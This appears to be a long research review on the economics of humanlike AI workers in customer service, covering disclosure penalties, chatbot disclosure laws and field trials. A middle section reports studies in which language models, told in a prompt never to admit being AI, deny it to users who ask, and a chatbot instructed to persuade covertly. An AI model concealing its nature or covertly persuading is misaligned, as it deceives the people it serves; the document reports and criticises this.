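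Other recent experiments do vary disclosure, though mostly for AI-written text, and their results conflict. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a trial that ran from November 2024 to August 2025 with 152,634 users of an Asian car marketplace, where the average vehicle costs about $62,000. Users saw the same kind of customer review summary with no label, a label crediting an AI, or a label crediting a human editor. The human-editor label can separate a dislike of AI from a reaction to labels in general. As the title suggests, the AI label can hurt. But *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's part in an advertisement had a positive effect. People don't expect an advertisement to listen or care, so these readers had less to lose than Luo's borrowers did.

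What customers learn about the AI matters as well. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the UK talked to a chatbot that had instructions to change their minds on an issue using facts, and to hide that it was trying to. People read different versions of a notice about the chatbot, and those whose version included its actual instructions were harder to persuade. The chatbot had no information about which version each person had read, so it couldn't adapt. On a sales call, everybody already knows what the caller wants. With an AI adviser, though, customers may care more about whose interests it serves than about whether it is human.

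*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, October 2026) reports the result most favourable to AI sellers. It tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company behind Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review or study registration. On the 20 sites with staffed live chat, Javo introduced itself as an AI. Of the visitors who wrote to it, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to human staff. Each conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with staff.

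Even a neutral researcher couldn't infer a disclosure penalty from these numbers, because the trial had no version of Javo that hid being an AI. Javo may have been a better seller than the staff and lost its lead by disclosing that it was an AI. Visitors who dislike bots could also ignore the chat window, which would leave Javo with the more tolerant ones. Tannenbaum acknowledges both the difference in disclosure and the possible difference in visitors. The paper is also inconsistent about when Javo counts as no worse than humans. It must fall short by less than 10% according to the plan, but by less than 7% according to the results.

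Experience softens the penalty, and the truck drivers reacted much more mildly, so it has probably shrunk for routine purchases. But driving jobs differ from loans, and none of these trials repeats Luo's comparison with a current language model. AI callers may also do worse for reasons unrelated to disclosure. This may be the case in debt collection, where Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found them substantially less effective than humans.

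### Trust in people who admit using AI

Experiments on trust suggest that the penalty persists even among people who think AI does good work, which would mean that doubts about quality aren't its only cause. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether people trust someone less for admitting to having used AI. The tasks ranged from communications and analytics to art, and the people making the admission included supervisors and subordinates. The admission consistently lowered trust across 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

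Schilke and Reimann tried to prevent the loss of trust by wording the admission differently, making it voluntary or mandatory, and telling people about the AI in advance. They report that none of this worked. They trace the loss to legitimacy, meaning roughly whether people see a way of working as proper and socially acceptable. They found that the loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't go away.

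This differs from Luo's explanation and is worse for premise 2, because a sense that using AI is improper could outlast the faults of today's systems, as could the moral objections that Friis and Riley measured.

However, these experiments measured trust in a human who had used AI, not in an AI that did the whole job. A manager who admits that AI drafted a message may look lazy or insincere, but a claims bot is unlikely to have that problem. Lower trust also doesn't always cost money, as Abel and Johnson found with their short story.

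Schilke and Reimann also found that people who use AI at work lose even more trust when somebody else reveals it than when they disclose it themselves. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes the resulting choice between admitting it despite the backlash and staying silent at the risk of a worse one. The researchers don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

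### The incentive to hide it

A firm in this position can compare the certain cost of disclosure with the possible cost of getting caught. Hiding the AI pays when

q × E < D.

Firms make more money by hiding that a worker is an AI when the cost of exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is less than the cost of disclosure. Suppose exposure would cost the invented firm $10 per call in lost customers and fines. If disclosure costs about $4 per call, hiding is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below roughly 40%. If disclosure costs $0.55, that chance must be below 5.5%. A smaller disclosure penalty therefore makes AI workers more attractive to firms and makes firms more willing to be honest about them.

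The chance that customers find out depends partly on whether they ask and whether the AI answers honestly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested both. *REALITYTEST* (2026) first surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the speaker was an AI. Other people suggested a video call or asked whether the speaker was married.

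Customers who ask whether a worker is an AI don't always get an honest answer. The researchers asked 17 text models directly, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about whether to admit to being an AI. The models admitted it in 8% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model. For six models that speak aloud, the range was 10% to 57%. Rates also varied within one company, as OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model.

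The researchers then added the line "Never say you are AI" to the prompts of the models that had admitted to being AI most often. Their admission rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI almost 90% of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5% of the time with that line in its prompt.

Earlier in the year, *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with six text models and a smaller set of questions. As plain assistants, most of the models admitted to being an AI nearly every time. When the instructions gave them a persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most admitted it less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade them to admit it, every model did so in less than 1.5% of cases. The researchers then added an opposing instruction to always disclose when asked, but the models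 still did so less than 25% of the time.

A firm that wants to hide its bot can therefore do so with one sentence, at least with the models available in early 2026. The firm, not the caller, pays for the model. If hiding the bot is worth $4 a call to an insurer, the insurer will prefer a model that conceals that it is an AI, and a developer who gives customers what they want will supply one. Such a model would be humanlike and obedient, but it would deceive the people it talks to. Gausen and colleagues propose training models to admit they are AIs in a way that the firms using them can't switch off. A developer who did this alone would risk losing those firms to a less scrupulous rival.

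### Disclosure laws at the end of 2026

A legal duty to disclose removes that risk if it binds every developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The notice must come by the first interaction, so a European firm can't use the late announcement that helped Luo's bots. *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, explains that the duty falls on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

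In the United States, disclosure rules depend on the state. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as the states with broad chatbot laws. Maine's is perhaps the broadest, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts it first in a list ordered roughly from broad to narrow. Hogan Lovells' *AI legislative updates in Maine and New York* explains that a business in Maine may not use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless it gives a clear and conspicuous notice. Utah requires a prominent disclosure in higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations, such as those involving financial, health or legal services. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* reports that the business must disclose in these cases even if the customer doesn't ask.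 California has had a bot law since 2019, and Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a new law will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027.

Many newer state laws cover only companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 such laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were expected to follow in 2027. However, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* dates Connecticut's to 1 October 2026. Connecticut and Washington go further than most. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion bot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks directly. New York has also passed a law, effective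 1 January 2027, against designing chatbots that pretend to be human to children, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The companion laws would do little for someone calling an insurer. Washington's, for example, exempts systems that firms use only for customer service. Maine protects callers more, but it requires a firm to disclose that its phone agent is an AI only if the agent could pass for a person, so a stilted phone menu needs no announcement. A firm that buys a more humanlike voice may therefore also face the disclosure penalty.

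## Do humanlike features make an AI worker more valuable?

Someone who would rather deal with a person won't necessarily like a machine that resembles one. It depends on why they prefer a person. A customer who finds chatbots stilted may be happy with one that chats naturally, but a customer who wants somebody to care about the flood in their kitchen may get nothing from a sympathetic voice they know is synthetic.

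Humanlike features can also backfire. A human name and a relaxed manner lead customers to expect the AI to be as competent as a person. If it fails them, they may be more annoyed than they would be with an obvious machine.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, suggests that humanlike features should work best where customers mainly want a job done. It reports that people can treat artificial agents much like other people in practical dealings, but show them less moral concern. The review describes agents as having "instrumental value on par with humans" but lacking comparable intrinsic value.

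A fair test of premise 2 must compare a more humanlike AI worker with a less humanlike one, among customers who know both are AIs. Few experiments do this, but the trial with Chinese truck drivers did.

### Truck drivers and filler words

Xu and colleagues worked with YunYou Freight, a platform that matches loads with drivers. Its voice bot called 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route, described a load and asked whether they could take it. The bot didn't negotiate. When drivers asked about the price, it said somebody would discuss it later.

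The researchers assigned each driver at random to one of six versions of the call. The plain version didn't mention being a bot, and roughly 85% of drivers responded to it and 35% showed interest in the load. Other versions added interjections such as "well" and "super", filler words such as "so, um", or both. Two versions announced at the start that the caller was an AI. The online appendix by Xu, Dai and Yan gives the results for each version, compared here with the plain one:

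| Version of the bot | Share of drivers who responded | Share interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, announced as an AI | −11 points | +1 point (not significant) |
| Interjections | +6 points | +10 points |
| Filler words | +7 points | +20 points |
| Interjections and filler words | +7 points | +13 points |
| Interjections and filler words, announced as an AI | +2 points (not significant) | +15 points |

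The bot's announcement that it was a bot drove away about one in eight of the drivers who would otherwise have responded, but it had no detectable effect on how many wanted the load. Most of the drivers who dropped out would probably have turned the job down anyway, so the announcement appears to have lost little business.

Premise 2 can be tested by comparing the two bots that announced they were AI. The humanlike one got responses from about 13 more drivers in every 100 and interested about 14 more. If an interested driver were worth $2 to the platform (an invented figure), the filler words and interjections would be worth 28 cents a call. Announcing the AI lowered the humanlike bot's response rate by about 5.5 percentage points, half as much as it lowered the plain bot's.

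This is the best evidence for premise 2 so far, though some drivers may not have understood the announcement. In the sample recordings, the bot introduces itself as the company's "AI customer service" and a moment later as "the dispatcher", which is also what the unannounced bot calls itself. A driver who half-heard the first phrase and then heard a hesitant voice saying "um" could easily have concluded that a person was calling. Part of the benefit of humanlike speech may therefore come from leading drivers to think the bot is a person despite the announcement, and that part would disappear if they knew it was an AI.

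The extra interest was also mostly lukewarm. Only the version with filler words alone significantly raised the share of drivers in the platform's highest category of interest, and only by about 3 points. The trial measured what drivers told the bot they would do, so it doesn't show how many more loads drivers delivered.

Xu and colleagues think the humanlike bot earned more trust, since drivers also told it more about themselves and their trucks. The researchers also compared 572 drivers before and after the platform adopted the new speech for all its calls. Responses rose by about 7 points and interest by about 12. There was no comparison group this time, so a busier season could account for some of the rise. All of this happened by mid-December 2022, before most people had used anything like ChatGPT.

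Even if the benefit is real, a vendor would struggle to charge for it, because any rival can quickly add "um" to a script.

### A chatbot called Teddy

In an earlier experiment, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) found that a humanlike bot can win more customers and also make them harder to please. *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* describes their work with an American clothing retailer that buys back used maternity clothes. Customers described their clothes to a Facebook Messenger chatbot, which made them an offer. Those who accepted gave their address and printed a shipping label.

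The researchers gave the bot a random selection of three humanlike features. The first, which they called social presence, included a human name, casual language and signals that somebody was reading and typing. The second was a delay that made the bot reply at a typist's speed of 70 words a minute. The third was a joke just before the offer.

The share of customers who completed the process was 2.6% with none of these features and 10.8 percentage points higher with all three. That is a fivefold increase, but only about 27 of the 323 participants finished, so a handful of customers could have changed the result considerably. In a second trial with 546 people, the researchers tested social presence alone and found an increase of about 5 points, which was barely statistically significant.

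The wording of the greetings makes both results hard to interpret. The plain bot opened with "Hello I am an automated service bot", and the one with social presence opened with "Hi I'm Teddy". Teddy was more humanlike, but it also didn't tell customers that it was a bot. Luo and colleagues had found that telling them could sharply reduce sales, so some of Teddy's success may have come from leaving this out. The second trial can't separate the two effects at all.

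The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the researchers varied this at random. Customers of the plain bot showed no clear response to the amount, but customers of the fully humanlike bot responded strongly. From the paper's estimates, the humanlike bot's lead in percentage points is

lead = 10.9 + 21.1 × (offer − $3.50),

with the offer in dollars. The lead is 10.9 points at the usual price and disappears when the offer falls by about 52 cents. The exact figure means little with so few sales. But a plausible explanation is that people take a machine's price as given and suspect a person of trying it on. Schanke and colleagues suggest that customers who see the bot as more human start to judge whether its offer is fair, or to negotiate.

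This makes humanlikeness less valuable to the retailer, because some of the extra sales depend on keeping the price up. It may benefit customers, since they examine the offer more carefully.

### Angry customers

Angry customers of a mobile phone company were less satisfied with its chatbot when it appeared more humanlike. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 35,000 of the bot's chats with customers in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*.

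The researchers then ran experiments to find out why. In one, 419 angry participants had a simulated chat with either a humanlike or a plain bot. Participants thought worse of the company when the bot was humanlike, but only if it had failed to solve their problem. In other experiments, the researchers traced the effect to expectations. People expected a humanlike bot to perform better, and when the researchers lowered those expectations beforehand, angry participants no longer penalized it.

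An insurer that gives its claims bot a face and a name therefore risks losing goodwill among its angriest customers if the bot fails, and gains nothing from them if it works. Crolic and colleagues suggest detecting anger before the chat starts and sending angry customers to a plain bot, or having the humanlike bot admit its limits at the outset.

Better AI should reduce this problem, because the penalty appears only when the bot fails. But judging by the Australians' complaints in Twilio's survey, it hasn't gone away yet.

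### Have later studies changed the picture?

Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that humanlike features can help, but give little reason to think that more humanlikeness is generally better. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five field experiments with 123,946 sales and service calls by chatbots and found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a coquettish one. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and whether it was a weekday.

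*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 327 studies in which customers dealt with either a human or a robot, chatbot or algorithm. Customers were often sceptical of the machines but chose them and bought from them about as readily as from humans. Seeming humanlike clearly helped only one of the three kinds of machine, and for the others it made no difference or even did harm. Signs that the agent was a machine, such as speed and consistency, helped all three.

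This goes against premise 2 in an unexpected way, because these customers often accepted the machine without needing it to seem human. Customers sometimes prefer a machine. In an experiment from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 259 people read about athletic shoes whose maker used either an AI or a person to check that its manufacturing was ethical. Those who read about the AI were somewhat more inclined to buy the shoes, perhaps because nobody can bribe or befriend an algorithm, though they didn't have to buy any.

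The case for humanlike design seemed strongest on trust. *Bridging the trust gap*, which pools correlations from 40 publications, reports that people who see a chatbot as more humanlike also trust it more, especially in Eastern cultures. But these correlations can't show that seeming humanlike causes trust, because someone who already likes a chatbot may both trust it and describe it as humanlike.

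*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) reports an experiment that varied how humanlike a chatbot was. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. All of them knew it was an AI. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex, used slang and emojis, varied its response speed, and showed warmth and interest in the user. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and a neutral, factual tone.

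People found the first version more humanlike and sent it more messages. But in a game with real stakes, where they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, they entrusted the same amount to both versions. They also thought both were equally competent.

In a separate study by the same researchers, 76% of users in ten countries said they would prefer an even more humanlike AI than the one they had just talked to. As with the readers who said they would pay more for human writing, users' stated preferences were a poor guide to what they did when something was at stake. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, users mostly mentioned practical matters such as conversational flow and reply speed, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or morality.

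Reactions also differed by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike versions and more desire to use the AI again. Japanese participants reported less of both for one humanlike version, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about Eastern cultures. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

### What people would bid for an assistant that suits them

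Responses and messages are only indirect evidence about prices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a price for an assistant that matched their preferences, though not for one that resembled a human. In 2023, the researchers had asked 1,500 people how they wanted AI to behave and had them rate its answers. In 2025, they brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to try four assistants built on Meta's Llama models.

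One assistant was the standard model. Another was trained further on everyone's pooled ratings. A third had the same kind of training but also learned a profile of each user from that user's own ratings. The fourth was given only written instructions describing the user. Participants talked to all four side by side, without knowing which was which, about their values, a controversy, their emotional wellbeing and topics they chose.

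They then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each one, between nothing and $10. The bids followed the same random-price rule as in the game market, but they were hypothetical. The differences between bids are more informative than the amounts themselves, because the same people made all four bids and any habit of bidding too high would affect every bid.

Participants bid 43 cents a week more for the assistant trained on their own ratings than for the standard model, and 33 cents more for the one trained on everyone's ratings. They bid 22 cents less for the one with written instructions than for the standard model. About three quarters of the premium for the individually trained assistant therefore came from learning what people in general like. The extra 10 cents for fitting the individual was barely distinguishable from zero.

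An assistant trained to please people in this way also became more humanlike in one respect, because it was more inclined to present itself as a companion, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Another language model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers compared these scores with participants' ratings out of 100. An extra point for companionable behaviour went with a rating about 1 point higher, compared with a little over 2 for flattery and excessive agreement, and nearly 5 for specific, tailored content. The result for flattery is worrying if markets reward what users rate highly.

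The trained assistants wrote longer answers, which people preferred, so length explains part of their lead. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the assistant trained on pooled ratings lost much of its lead, although the individually trained one kept an advantage. Overall, these users placed much more value on an assistant that gave them something specific to use than on one that acted like a friend.

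### Personalities, names and job titles

People seem to get on better with an AI whose character resembles their own. UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* describes three experiments by Castiello and colleagues, each with roughly 100 participants. The researchers gave OpenAI models different psychological profiles, and participants had short text conversations with two versions. Participants felt closer to the version that resembled them.

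An employer might use this to match AI agents with the staff they work with. But colleagues who feel close don't necessarily work well together, and two anxious people may get along while making each other's decisions worse. The experiments measured closeness after a chat, so they don't show whether a matched agent would get more done.

Employers could also present an AI agent as a member of staff, with a name, a photograph and a job title. The nearest test is in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people made decisions with advice from a panel of three AIs. One task was to predict whether someone would want to see a dating partner again. Some participants got advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone, and the rest got standard ones. The first kind seemed more human to participants but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The participants with standard advisers came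 from an earlier study, so other differences between the studies may have affected the result.

Talking about AI as if it were a person may do even less. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people who read about AI in human terms with people who read about it in neutral ones. The evidence favoured no difference on all but one outcome, where it was inconclusive. Calling a claims system "our new colleague Emma" probably won't change what people think it can do, though it may well mislead callers into thinking they are speaking to a person.

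### Which tasks, and which kind of humanlikeness

If resembling a human were enough to make an AI more valuable, the gain would be largest in emotional tasks. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 people who exchanged personal questions and answers online with a partner. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human. Shi and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, were happy to confide in what they knew was a chatbot, but most of them had chosen it.

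Sorted by task, the main results look like this:

| Task | Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Xu and colleagues | Filler words and interjections | More interest, even after disclosure |
| Routine | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, tone, timing and warmth | More messages, no more trust |
| Emotional | Kleinert and colleagues | Partner (AI or human) and its label | AI ahead only when labelled human |
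| Adversarial | Schanke and colleagues | Name, delays and jokes | More sales, more sensitivity to price |
| Adversarial | Crolic and colleagues | Humanlike appearance | Harm when the bot failed angry customers |

Humanlike features look most useful in routine work, where the customer and the firm want the same thing and the call is short. These features are riskier when their interests conflict, because customers then hold the machine to the standards they apply to people.

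Most of these studies vary only surface cues. Adding "um" to a script changes how the bot sounds but not its decisions, and Teddy made the same offers as the nameless bot. Kirk and colleagues did change how their assistants behaved, but toward whatever users rated highly, which isn't the same as how a person would act. None of the experiments varied the AI's motives, which a customer could hardly detect in a five-minute call.

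Chess would allow a cleaner test of behaviour. A site could let players try Maia and a weakened Stockfish of the same strength, both without names or banter, and then bid real money for a month of games against each. If players bid more for Maia, they would be paying for an opponent that plays and makes mistakes like a person.

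## What employers pay for in service work

In the experiments so far, customers mostly chose for themselves, but at work the employer usually chooses. An employer will pay for a caller's comfort only if it brings in sales, keeps customers from leaving, prevents complaints or lowers legal risk. Premise 3 is that employers pay for it even when cheaper or better options exist.

Customers can have a strong preference that is worth very little to the firm. Take only the customers who leave because they had to deal with an AI. They cost the firm, per call,

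share of callers who mind × chance that one of them leaves × profit lost when they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of an insurer's callers mind talking to an AI, that one in 100 of those callers leaves over it, and that the insurer loses $200 in future profit for each one who leaves. Using the AI then loses the insurer an average of 80 cents a call. If a human clerk costs $4 a call more than the AI, the insurer makes more money with the AI, even though 40% of its callers object. The human clerk would break even only if one in 20 of the callers who mind left.

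Employers also pay only for what they measure. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in which some customer service agents got an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. These agents worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other agents' customers did. A manager who looked only at ratings would think the assistant a success and miss that it hadn't helped agents solve more problems. The best-rated fifth of agents did worse on both ratings and repeat contacts when they had the assistant.

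### Job interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a company that recruits call centre staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned nearly all of them to one of three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group, an AI voice agent called Anna interviewed those in the second, and those in the third could choose between the two. Anna followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

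Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, an increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to last a month in it. Much of that follows from the extra offers, but among applicants who had accepted an offer, those assigned to the AI were still 6% more likely to start and to last the month. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, only 15% predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 36% predicted fewer. Jabarian and Henkel add in the later version of their paper that the people hired this way were no less productive.

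The AI seems to have done better by being thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of those done by human recruiters. The recruiters more often screened people out partway through, and different recruiters asked different things. The AI asked everyone much the same things while still responding to their answers, so whoever made the hiring decision had more comparable information.

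Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, and a premium for humanlike AI depends on complaints like this. But it did the company almost no harm. Applicants were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend, and 92% of those with an offer accepted it, compared with 94% after a human interview, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest harm was that 5% of applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to one. A recruiter with tens of thousands of applicants can tolerate that loss, but an insurer could not tolerate losing 5% of its customers this way.

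When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI, but some may have done so because it was more convenient rather than because they liked it better. The AI could interview them whenever they wanted, including straight after the invitation. Among people applying from home, 82% chose it, compared with 69% of those who had already come to a recruitment office and presumably had less to gain from flexible timing. If people at home didn't reply to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so some may also have chosen it simply because it was already on the line.

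People may also choose the interviewer who will make them look better. Those who picked the AI scored slightly lower on the company's language and analytical tests. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when an employer can treat the choice as information about the applicant. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer makes more bad hires. If the employer uses it without telling them, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. When everyone knows what the choice reveals, weak applicants still do worse than under random assignment. An insurer that let callers choose between a human and an AI clerk might have a similar problem if people with inflated claims preferred to deal with the AI.

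The savings depend on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 where wages are low, as in the Philippines, and $6.37 where they are high. An AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor. Assuming a one-off cost of $10,000 to set up the AI, the number of interviews needed to recover it is

n = $10,000 ÷ (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview).

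The cheapest AI breaks even at 8,475 interviews in the Philippines and 1,972 in a high-wage country. The most expensive AI never breaks even in the Philippines. The company didn't hire any faster with AI, either. Recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after an interview they did themselves.

After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company, with the title Chief AI Economist. The experiment was publicly registered in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the results.

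### Debt collection

AI did much worse at getting people to pay what they owed. Choi and colleagues studied a large Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The lender introduced AI callers in 2018, and the study covers debts it was chasing in 2021 and 2022. The AI callers sorted whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories and replied from a script, in a voice people could easily tell was synthetic.

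The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently, and moved larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan should be similar to borrowers who owe 301, so Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above the cutoff. They measured how much of the overdue amount the lender recovered, counting later payments as worth less. After a month, the AI had recovered 9 percentage points less than the humans. After a year, it was still about 5 points behind.

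The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Human callers handled half of these cases throughout, while the AI handled the other half for four days before humans took over. By the end of the four days, the AI was 12 points behind. The humans then made up most of the difference, but a gap of 0.7 points remained after a year, or about 1% of what the lender would otherwise have recovered. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

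Oddly, four days of bad phone calls still mattered a year later. To check whether any poor start has this effect, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced human. Those borrowers also paid less at first, but they caught up within days or a few weeks. This suggests that borrowers particularly resent hearing from a machine. But even the inexperienced callers were much better than the AI, so a human who was as bad at the job as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

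Callers try to get borrowers to promise to pay by a certain time, because people dislike breaking their word. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make such a promise to the AI than to a human, and those who did were less likely to keep it. Borrowers who promised a human that they would pay were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who talked to a human and didn't promise. With the AI, the difference was only 13 points.

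So a promise to a machine may not feel very binding, perhaps because people feel they owe a machine nothing or are less ashamed to let it down. The numbers don't prove this, since borrowers decide for themselves whether to promise, and those who promised the AI may differ from those who promised a human. The AI's calls were also shorter, averaging 28 seconds against 47 for humans, so it may just have been bad at handling excuses. The humans also called more often, though Choi and colleagues find that this explains only a small part of the gap.

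The human advantage is much smaller after callers' pay is subtracted. On debts of around 300 yuan, it is no longer statistically detectable by the end of the year. In the randomised experiment, which covers larger debts, humans come out ahead by about 4 yuan for every 1,000 yuan overdue, or roughly 55 US cents on $140. These comparisons leave out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, as well as the cost of developing the AI. The lender used AI for its smallest debts and often for the first few days of larger ones, and paid for humans after that, which is consistent with valuing humans for the money they bring in.

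### Getting information and getting a sacrifice

A job applicant has every reason to answer questions fully, so an interviewer mainly has to ask good ones. A lender, however, has to get a borrower to give up money. Shame and a sense of obligation help, and a human caller may be better at producing both. Choi and colleagues expect the same when people are asked for other sacrifices, and give the example of reporting an accident honestly for an insurance claim. Most of the insurer's call about the burst pipe is an interview, but the clerk may also need the policyholder to admit that the pipe had been leaking for months.

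The studies also used very different technology, which could explain much of the contrast. Anna ran on a modern language model and could hold a conversation, while the debt collector matched replies to a script. The lender upgraded its AI several times. One improved version recovered 3 points more in the first five days than an earlier one, but the lasting damage was no smaller. These upgrades were modest, however, compared with the change from scripts to language models. Separating the two explanations would require a trial in which a current voice agent, introduced as an AI, asks people for money.

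If such an agent talked as well as a human and still recovered less, lenders would have a lasting reason to pay for humans. That would support premise 1 and count against premise 2. A humanlike voice would help only as long as borrowers mistook it for a person. Choi and colleagues also raise the possibility that once people can't tell the difference, they will assume every caller is an AI. Human callers would then lose their advantage too.

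### Jobs, and two famous reversals

The United States had about 2.67 million customer service representatives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Their median pay was $21.53 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations, so a ten-minute call costs about $3.60 in wages. If an AI does equally good work for almost nothing, a customer's preference for a human has to be worth at least that much per call to the employer to justify hiring one, and more once training and management are included.

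The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of these jobs to fall by 5% by 2035. An older edition of the page gave the same figure for the decade to 2032, so its forecasters haven't become more pessimistic since chatbots improved. They mention that some companies keep their own service centres to stand out from competitors, which is the kind of motive premise 3 requires. But firms also keep human staff for other reasons, such as software that can't yet do the job, and a head count doesn't show which reason applies.

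Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one of two companies that became well known for going back to human workers. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot with OpenAI and announced that the chatbot did the work of 700 agents. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he thought this was critical for the brand and conceded that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality".

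Siemiatkowski hoped the recruits would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms, though many people thought Klarna was replacing its AI with humans. Klarna kept the chatbot, and its workload grew. By June 2025 it was handling about 1.3 million conversations a month, which Klarna equated to the work of 800 agents, according to Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025). Klarna also said the chatbot had cut the average time to resolve a query from 12 minutes to under two, though that is easier to achieve when humans get the hard queries.

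Klarna still plans to shrink. In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected its workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 through attrition, not layoffs (Fortune, 2026). In November it announced another AI product, a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). AI still does most of the routine work, but Klarna does pay something to keep humans available and gives its brand as a reason. This is real but limited support for premise 3.

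The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more completely, but they involved only 45 customer service roles. In July 2025 the bank said it no longer needed these staff, after introducing an AI voice bot that it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The staff's union called this an "outright lie" and said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, as National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI* reports. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

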